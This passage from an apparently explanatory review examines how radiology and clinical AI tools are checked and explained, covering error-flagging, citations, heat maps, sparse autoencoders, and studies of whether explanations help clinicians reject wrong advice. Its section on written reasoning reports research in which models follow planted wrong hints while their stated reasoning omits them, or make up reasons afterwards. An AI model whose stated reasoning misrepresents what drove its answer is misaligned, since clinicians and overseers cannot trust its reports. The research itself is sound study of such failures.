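The reviewer sees 65 flags, and 16 of them, or about one in four, mark a real error. In general, if p is the share of sentences that are wrong, the share of flags that are real is:

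sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely change the share of flags that are real errors (20 of 69, or 29%), but raising the specificity to 99% would bring it to about 62%, because false alarms would fall from 49 to about 10. Published tests often use data with many planted errors, which hides the problem. If half of the sentences were wrong, 94% of the same checker's flags would be real errors.

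Checking every flag may still be worthwhile even if only one in four marks a real error. If opening a source takes 20 seconds, the reviewer needs about 22 minutes to check the 65 flags, or less than a minute and a half for each error she finds. But after several false alarms in a row, she may stop opening the sources. She may also assume that any unflagged sentence is right, although 4 of the 935 unflagged sentences are wrong.

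Language models raise a larger share of false alarms when they check real reports than when they check reports with planted errors. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, used language models to look for errors in 1,000 ordinary radiology reports. With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3 flagged 192 reports, and reviewers confirmed an error in 12 (6%). Many of the false alarms came from trivial mismatches, such as dates in the header. A three-step version removed the headers, listed possible errors and then re-examined each one. It flagged 88 reports, and 14 of them (16%) contained a real error.

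This is a clear improvement, since the reviewers had less than half as many reports to read and found no fewer errors overall. But they read only the flagged reports, so the study doesn't show how many errors both versions missed. The models were also given only the text, so they could detect when a report's conclusion contradicted its findings, but not when both were wrong about the image.

In the simulated radiology department, 32% of the actions that the combined checks blocked would have caused a violation. The agents revised the other 68% and carried on, but a clinician would have to spend time on each false alarm.

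### What citations do to physicians' decisions

Links and flags are useful only if clinicians make better decisions with them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total.

For each question, a physician first answered alone. She then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. CORA is a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before a language model (Llama 4 Scout) answers. She rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and then kept or changed her own. The relevant sentences were highlighted, but the passages didn't name the guideline or textbook they came from, so its reputation couldn't influence her. Nobody told the physicians that some of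 CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

The researchers then looked at the decisions where only one side was right:

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
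| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought that a citation supported CORA's answer, they were far more likely to accept its advice, whether good or bad. In 15 of 23 cases, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one that seemed to have support.

The citations may not have caused either change. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations gave support, after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers didn't randomly assign supporting and unsupporting citations. Whatever made the answer convincing to a physician may have led her both to read the passage more favourably and to switch. Some questions may also have had an attractive wrong answer, which made physicians doubt themselves and made a loosely related passage look relevant.

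The 35% estimate is also imprecise, as it is based on 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they write elsewhere that showing citations "made an incorrect answer look grounded", which is a stronger claim than their study design supports.

The study also does not show that citations produced the overall gain in accuracy. Every physician saw citations, so CORA's answer alone might have helped just as much, and some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look without any help. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, less than half of the original set, so its citations would probably be weaker in the clinic.

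Chanda and colleagues cite research that gives some support for a causal effect, in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers. The participants weren't experts, and the researchers measured their self-reported trust, not their decisions. A direct test would give physicians right and wrong answers and randomly pair each with a passage that proves it, one that is only on the same topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage.

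### When the gain outweighs the loss

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the differences were causal. Seeing support would then raise the adoption of correct advice by 43 percentage points (from 34% to 77%) and lower the resistance to wrong advice by 57 points (from 92% to 35%). Let A be the number of cases where only the AI is right, and B the number where only the physician is right. The net gain in correct decisions is:

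0.43 × A − 0.57 × B

This is positive when A is more than 57/43, or about 1.3, times B. In the study, A was 171 and B was 48, a ratio of about 3.6, so these physicians would have gained a good deal on balance.

A specialist in her own field might not benefit from seeing support. Say she is right 90% of the time, the software is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, only the software is right in 8 and only she is right in 18. On the same assumptions, seeing support would lead her to gain about 3 correct decisions and lose about 10. A general practitioner faced with a rare disease is more likely to benefit overall.

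The sum also weights every decision equally. If changing a right answer to a wrong one does twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the ratio has to exceed about 2.7 to 1.

This calculation assumes that support is equally likely for right and wrong advice. The balance improves if support accompanies right advice more often. In the study, physicians saw support in 71% of the cases where only CORA was right and in 48% of those where only the physicians were right. Chanda and colleagues suggest widening this gap by having the software warn when its search found little, show whether a passage proves the answer or is only on the same subject, and require a deliberate check before the physician changes her mind.

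## Can an explanation show why the model wrote what it wrote?

Researchers can sometimes show which part of an image, or which signal inside a model, led the model to write a phrase. No method yet does this reliably for every sentence of a report, and many explanations that look convincing fail when researchers test them.

A source link helps a radiologist check whether a statement such as "unchanged from the previous examination" is true, while an explanation is supposed to show why the model wrote it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes plausible explanations, which match what a clinician would expect, from faithful ones, which reflect the model's computation. A clinician can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing the image, the model or the explanation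 and seeing whether the others change as they should.

The review gives the example of models that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. A faithful heat map would highlight the drain, which would look wrong to a radiologist. She would probably prefer an unfaithful map that highlighted the edge of the lung, because it would look right.

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM, one of the most common ways to make a heat map, works on image networks whose last layers hold a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each position. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of grid k at position (i, j), and let y be the model's score for an output, such as the word "opacity". Grad-CAM first gives each grid a weight:

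wₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The derivative is the rate at which the score rises as that value rises, so a large weight means that more of the pattern would make "opacity" more likely. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and looks bright. A position where their values are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes zero.

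In the invented draft, the map for "hazy opacity" should be bright over the lower right lung. If it is bright over a cable on the patient's chest instead, the radiologist has a good reason to look again. The map for "unchanged" is much less useful. The model probably wrote that word because it is common in radiologists' reports, but a heat map can only highlight parts of the image. Software often scales the colours to the brightest point, which can make a weak influence look strong.

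The maps are also coarse. Many networks use a grid of about 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers a width of about 5 centimetres on a 35-centimetre film, and the nodule that the draft missed is about one centimetre across.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested faithfulness by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but those from some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly did. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, which is probably why they had looked convincing. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still leave out most of what influenced the output.

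*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located abnormalities less accurately than a radiologist, especially those that were small or had complex shapes. It's hard to tell from this how faithful the maps were. A map may miss the outline because it misrepresents the model, or because the model used something outside the outline. Even a perfectly faithful map of the chest-drain model would score badly for the second reason.

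Newer methods haven't solved the problem. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, different methods often disagree about the same image because each defines importance differently. Grad-CAM uses derivatives, for instance, while a method called LIME hides patches of the image and records how the output changes. If one map highlights a mass and another the edge of the film, a radiologist will be tempted to believe the one that matches her own impression. The review advises against this because she would then be using the maps to confirm what she already thought rather than to check the model.

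### Written reasoning

Language models can also produce a written explanation, either as a justification after the answer or as reasoning before it (called a chain of thought). A model can fabricate these explanations in the same way as it fabricates findings. The rationale for the invented draft might read, "The opacity has the same size and density as before, so it is unchanged." This would be plausible but false, because the model received no earlier film.

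Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning by adding a misleading cue to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. If the cue changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a cue, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."

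When the hint was wrong, the models still chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. All three models have successors, which may behave differently. A hint this blunt is also close to an instruction, so the result doesn't show how often a model would follow a subtler cue, such as a referring doctor's guess in the reason for the examination.

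*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a study of general-purpose models, found that reasoning can carry a hint's influence to the answer without ever mentioning the hint. For example, a hint towards pneumonia might lead a model to focus on the fever and cough, which might then lead it to the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete, but the fever and cough would still have contributed to the answer.

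The explanation users see may also be less complete than what the model wrote first. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that general-purpose models sometimes acknowledge a hint in their preliminary thinking but leave it out of the visible answer. The rate of these mismatches ranged from 38.7% to 72.2%, depending on the type of hint. A product that shows only the final justification would hide the acknowledgement.

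Researchers can also remove a stated reason and ask the question again. When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the material behind one reasoning step at a time, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 exam questions. In one question, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited both the abnormal facial features and the heart. Its answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect, but not when they removed the facial features. Overall, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The share was 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong.

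Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and make up the reasons afterwards. They may be right, but the test can't distinguish a made-up reason from one of several good ones. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from fever, cough and an opacity might make the same diagnosis without the cough, although the cough was one of her reasons. Correct answers probably have more supporting reasons than wrong ones, which would produce the same pattern. Chance may also contribute, because when the researchers repeated the unaltered questions, the models gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs. Some answers might therefore have changed even if nobody had removed anything.

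Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning about images more directly in *Position, Not Provenance*. They had two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, reason about a scan, then used another model to change one detail of that reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, so that it implied a different answer. When they inserted the edited reasoning as though the medical model had just written it, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. When they presented it as outside evidence, the figures fell to 33.3% and 55.9%.

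In these models, the written reasoning often affects the answer. Both models followed changes between left and right least reliably, which is worrying because a report has to distinguish the right lung from the left. But the test shows only that the answer depends on the reasoning, which the model also wrote. If the reasoning begins with "there is a mass in the right lower lobe", the test doesn't show whether the mass came from the image or from patterns the model learned in training.

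Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that models often answered questions about medical images less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The researchers suspect that a small early mistake about the image grows as the reasoning builds on it.

These experiments all used questions with short answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithful reasoning the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical models, and notes that the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues covers only multiple-choice questions. The test is harder to run on a report because a changed sentence may reflect a different finding or only different wording.

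### Features inside the model

Researchers can also look for the cause of a phrase inside the model. At each step of its work, a model represents what it has processed so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it in many unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few learned patterns, called features:

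x ≈ x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a fixed starting point, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each h is how strongly that feature is active. For a film that shows a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, the sum might be b + 3.1 × (pacemaker) + 1.8 × (enlarged heart), with thousands of other features at zero.

The autoencoder computes the strengths as h = max(0, Wx + c), where W and c are also learned. In the basic version, training minimises:

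‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first part penalises a sum that doesn't match the original activations. The second penalises active features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list that is easier to read but less exact.

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) used this method to write chest X-ray reports. Its system, SAE-Rad, splits the output of an image encoder into 49,152 possible features. A language model names each feature by reading radiologists' reports on the films that activate that feature most. For a new film, another language model turns the descriptions of the active features into a report. A radiologist could trace a phrase such as "hazy opacity" back to a feature and look at other films that activate it.

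SAE-Rad scored 37.2 on a measure of factual agreement with radiologists' reports, about the same as one existing model (36.9) but well below the best, MAIRA-2 (50.4). To test the features, the researchers changed one at a time and had an image generator draw the result. Raising the pacemaker feature added a pacemaker to the image, and lowering it removed one. The feature for an enlarged heart worked the same way.

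Abdulaal and colleagues call the system "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder, but two examples can't establish that. The feature names are a particular weakness because they come from reports. If most X-rays with a chest drain have reports that mention a collapsed lung, a feature that detects drains could be named "collapsed lung". *MedSAE* (2025), a similar study of another medical image model, notes that medical experts still need to validate its automatically named features.

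*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to MAIRA-2 itself, which writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. A language model described each feature, and the researchers tested whether the description predicted when the feature was active. Of 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The language model received only text, so it may have missed features that respond to something in the image.

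The researchers then strengthened individual features while MAIRA-2 wrote reports on 7,906 X-ray studies, to see whether the text would change to match the features' descriptions. It mostly didn't match them. Even with the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed as expected without any other changes. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones, and about 35% of reports didn't change at all.

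One of the successes is relevant to the invented "unchanged". The researchers strengthened a feature described as "Describing findings without comparison to prior images". "Lung volumes are lower" became "lung volumes are low", and all mention of an earlier study disappeared. But the description of the outlines of the heart and the centre of the chest also went from "unchanged" to "unremarkable". An outline can be unchanged and still abnormal, yet the language model that judged the results gave this report a score of zero for unintended changes. The real success rate may therefore be lower than 11.3%.

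A more alarming failure occurred when the researchers strengthened a feature for notifying colleagues by telephone. The new report described a collapsed lung that the original had ruled out.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, reduced invented comparisons without an autoencoder. They took pairs of reports on the same image, one that referred to earlier examinations and one that didn't, and found the direction in which the model's activations differed. Steering the model away from that direction lowered a score for invented comparisons by about a fifth, from 0.237 to 0.189, and made the reports more accurate about the findings. This supports the idea that "unchanged" comes partly from a reporting habit separate from what the model detects in the image. For a single report,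 a developer could apply the same steering and check whether "unchanged" disappears while "hazy opacity" stays.

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, chose features by their effects instead of their names. They switched off single features in three report generators, counted how the errors changed, and then weakened the harmful features and strengthened the helpful ones together. On the main test set, one generator, RadVLM, changed as follows:

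| Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| All significant errors, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The main quality score still rose, from 27.7 to 28.8, because its formula gives more weight to a recovered finding than to a new false one. On a second set of X-rays, total errors fell by 713. These features clearly affect the text, but the same feature often reduces one kind of error and increases another, so there is probably no single feature that controls hallucination.

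### Models that write from named concepts

Developers can also build a model that has to pass through named clinical concepts before it writes. In this design, called a concept bottleneck, an image network g scores every item on a fixed list, and a writer f receives only the scores:

scores = g(image)
report = f(scores)

For the invented film, the list might show an opacity in the right lower lung at 0.91, fluid at 0.03, a nodule at 0.08, and "comparison with earlier film: not available". The writer would then have no basis for "unchanged". The radiologist could also see that the model gave the omitted nodule a low score. She could change 0.08 to 1 and have the software rewrite the report, but she would have to spot the nodule herself first, because a healthy lung might also score 0.08. If the list didn't include nodules, she would have no score to correct.

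To test such a model, researchers change one score and check that only the matching statement changes. The model may fail this test because its scores carry hidden information. If the network learns to give one kind of patient an opacity score of 0.91 and another kind 0.93, the language model that writes the report can use the difference to choose statements unrelated to opacity. The language model may also ignore its input. If it was trained on radiologists' reports, it could add "unchanged" because the word is common in those reports, even when the input list shows that no comparison is available. Fixed sentence templates would prevent this, but they can't describe anything unusual.

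SAE-Rad comes close to this design, but it learns its concepts in training instead of using ones clinicians chose. Heo and colleagues follow the same principle when they advise writing heart ultrasound reports only from verified measurements.

A related method tests whether an ordinary model is sensitive to a concept. As *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes it, researchers collect images with and without the concept, such as lung nodules with spiky and smooth edges, and find the direction v that separates their activations. They then count the share of cases in which moving the activations along v raises the score for cancer:

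share of cases with ∇y · v > 0

If the share is 90%, spiky edges usually raise the model's suspicion score. But the share is calculated across many patients, and the patient on the screen may be among the other 10%.

### A faithful account of a wrong reading

For a single report, each method can answer a narrow question if it passes its own test:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
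|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Which part of the film raised the score for "opacity" | What the model took that part to be, and any influence from outside the image |
| Written reasoning | Whether the conclusion depends on a stated step | Where that step came from |
| Internal feature | Whether changing one signal removes a phrase | Whether the signal has the right name |
| Named concepts | Which findings the writer received, and their scores | Whether the scores are right |

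An explanation of why the model wrote a statement does not show that the statement is true. Suppose the model reports an opacity in the right lung, but the hazy patch is the shadow of a breast, which can look similar on a frontal film. A perfectly faithful explanation would trace the word "opacity" to the grey area over the lower right lung. The radiologist would learn why the model made the mistake, but she would still have to read the film to recognise it as a mistake.

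In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should largely give up on explaining opaque models to their users and have experts verify the outputs instead. They reason that an explanation that captured everything the model does would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This goes too far, because an incomplete explanation can still be correct about one cause. If suppressing the model's tendency to make comparisons reliably removes the word "unchanged" from a report, that tendency was part of the reason the word appeared, whatever else the model was doing.

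Their practical advice is still right for a radiologist reviewing a draft. She can check the word "unchanged" more quickly and conclusively by looking up the earlier scan in the archive than by studying the model's activations. Explanations are more useful to developers, who can compare thousands of cases. If the heat maps for "collapsed lung" keep highlighting chest drains, developers can test the model on patients who haven't had a drain yet, since those patients are the ones who need the diagnosis.

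## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong output?

In most experiments, explanations don't make people better at rejecting an AI system's wrong output. They often lead people to follow the system's advice more, whether it is right or wrong, which raises overall accuracy if the system is usually right. The clearest exception involved logic questions, where readers could check the explanation against the text in front of them. Nearly all of this evidence concerns single diagnoses or answers, not full reports.

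### Does a clinician need a reason?

The case for requiring explanations starts from the clinician's responsibility to justify decisions to the patient, who has little to consider if told only that the software is usually right. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch imagine an opaque system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and list the side effects, but can't explain why the system ranks this operation above a smaller one, which is probably what she most wants to know.

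An explanation might also show that a model made a prediction for a bad reason. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. A doctor who saw this would realise that the model was partly repeating what staff already believed, and would know to distrust it if the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits.

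The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works before using it. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. On this view, a doctor may rely on software that has passed equally demanding tests. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) adds that explanations can mislead. A doctor who sees a heat map may assume that the model noticed whatever she would have noticed in the highlighted area. The paper recommends thorough testing on many different groups of patients instead.

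The comparison with drugs is a good argument about whether a hospital should adopt the software, but a weaker one about whether a doctor should accept an individual draft. A doctor can't tell by inspecting a tablet whether it will work in a particular patient, but she can inspect a draft before she signs it, and she needs a way to find the wrong ones. Only empirical evidence can show whether explanations help her do that.

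If explanations expose bad reasoning, as one side argues, clinicians who see them should reject more wrong advice and still accept the right advice. If they only make the output look well founded, as the other side argues, clinicians should accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Experiments can't settle the whole dispute, because doctors may owe patients reasons even if the reasons don't improve accuracy. But those reasons don't have to come from the model. The breast cancer patient's doctor could use trial results and the patient's own tests to argue for or against the operation.

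### Trust, agreement and discrimination

Papers on explanations often treat three outcomes as if they were one:

- Trust: the clinician reports more confidence in the system.
- Agreement: she follows its advice more often.
- Discrimination: she gets better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice.

The field concentrates on users' trust for historical reasons. Afroogh and colleagues trace much of the research to a 2016 programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that made trust its central aim.

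More agreement can look like better discrimination because both can raise accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the share of right advice that people follow, and r the share of wrong advice that they reject. Their accuracy is:

p × a + (1 − p) × r

Explanations can raise doctors' overall accuracy even if doctors reject fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and doctors follow 70% of its right advice and reject 50% of its wrong advice. They are correct in 66% of cases (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5). If explanations lead them to follow 80% of the right advice but reject only 40% of the wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 72% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4).

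A simple measure of discrimination is the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In this invented example, the gap is 20 percentage points both times (70 − 50 and 80 − 60), so the doctors follow both kinds of advice more often but are no better at telling them apart.

### Reviews of clinicians' trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies, all from before April 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, they could increase or reduce trust, depending on how clear and coherent the explanations were. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had only two physicians.

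Trust and performance didn't always change together. In one of the ten, Gaube and colleagues showed doctors chest X-rays with or without marks that explained the AI's advice. The marks barely affected trust, but internal and emergency medicine physicians made more accurate diagnoses with them. Radiologists didn't clearly benefit, perhaps because they didn't need help finding the abnormality.

Two more of the studies, by Naiseh and colleagues, looked at how cancer doctors and pharmacists used explanations. Some skipped them because they were slow to read or seemed redundant. Others consulted them mainly to confirm what they already thought. An explanation can't correct a clinician's mistake if she skips it or reads it mainly for confirmation.

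A larger scoping review from 2026, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. The review also points out that a loss of trust can be a good result, as in two studies where explanations reduced clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong.

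### Heat maps and similar cases

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a well-known experiment on biased AI. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions.

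Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so this difference could be due to chance. The result is compatible with heat maps undoing none of the harm or more than half of it, but not all of it.

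Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation in *Care to Explain?*. They had 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. "Local" explanations pointed to the suspicious region, and "global" ones showed similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones, according to RSNA, the journal's publisher.

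Pointing to a region therefore made correct advice more useful but didn't make wrong advice easier to spot. Physicians did badly with wrong advice under both types of explanation. Because every physician saw an explanation, the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without one. Prinster and colleagues also found that the type of explanation affected physicians' decisions without their noticing, so asking physicians which type helps would be a poor way to choose one.

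The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment that tested an AI's predictions with and without a heat map. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map could be due to chance. The neurosurgeons were already doing well with the prediction alone, which left little room for the heat map to help.

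### Written explanations for lay people and doctors

Language models can now put an explanation into fluent prose. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay participants saw 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave advice that was right for ten and wrong for two. Participants saw either the bare answer with a confidence level or the same with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. This is how much the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

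| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, accuracy still rose by about 2.9 points overall. If both effects stayed the same, written explanations would raise average accuracy for any classifier that is right more than about 58% of the time. Someone who measured only overall accuracy would therefore recommend written explanations, even though they made people worse at rejecting wrong output.

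GPT-4V wrote its explanations after the classifier had chosen an answer, so it was justifying a decision that it hadn't made. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation included the words "The shape of one half does not match the other half". That could be true of the mole, but the lay reader didn't know that harmless moles can look like this too.

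The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. They were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, and the AI's suggestions raised this by about 21 percentage points. Written explanations helped less than the bare answer (17.7 points versus 25.8), though the difference could be due to chance.

Wrong suggestions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* goes further, reporting that incorrect AI assistance did not cause clinicians to make mistakes. But the physicians had so few right answers to begin with that their accuracy couldn't have fallen far even if they had copied every wrong suggestion, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't change the score.

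A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more, gives better evidence for the role of expertise. The physicians' resistance was also limited when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. In that case, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose most with written explanations, by 19 points. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the effect of training more cautiously, as sharp but not complete.

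One benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 versus 0.08). A doctor who knows when she might be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test, though the experiment allowed neither.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) seems more favourable to explanations. In this experiment, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without GPT-4. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as the first item in a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification.

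Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. The researchers attribute the gain to radiologists' improved ability to judge whether the model was correct.

Their own figures on wrong diagnoses don't support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those with little explanation, so the reasoning didn't make them more likely to reject a mistake. They followed 80.0% of such diagnoses when given the list of five, perhaps because it looked complete enough that they stopped considering other diagnoses.

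Part of the 7.2-point gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. Radiologists followed about 90% of right diagnoses, so those five extra points could account for up to 4.5 points of the gain. Spitzer and colleagues found that reasoning still helped after they adjusted for the model's correctness, but not significantly among cases where its correctness was the same in every format. That comparison left out some of the cases where advice mattered most, so it isn't decisive either.

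GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so a radiologist could have raised her score by copying all its answers without judging which were right.

### Used cars and logic puzzles

Two experiments from outside medicine measured more directly how often people agreed with AI advice and how well they told right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but weren't dealers or appraisers. Each looked at 16 car listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right 75% of the time, and half the participants also saw its explanation.

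Explanations made people follow more correct advice, but there was no clear evidence that they helped people reject more wrong advice. People followed 74.6% of correct advice with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the shares of correct and wrong advice they followed grew from 9.9 to 12.3 percentage points with explanations, which could also be due to chance.

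Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the written specifications, alongside its overall advice. When the two assessments agreed, showing them reduced the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but people treated it as confirmation. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. A radiology system that displayed separate assessments of the image and the patient's history might have the same effect, especially since one model could produce both and make the same error in each.

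*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of explanations depends on the task. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

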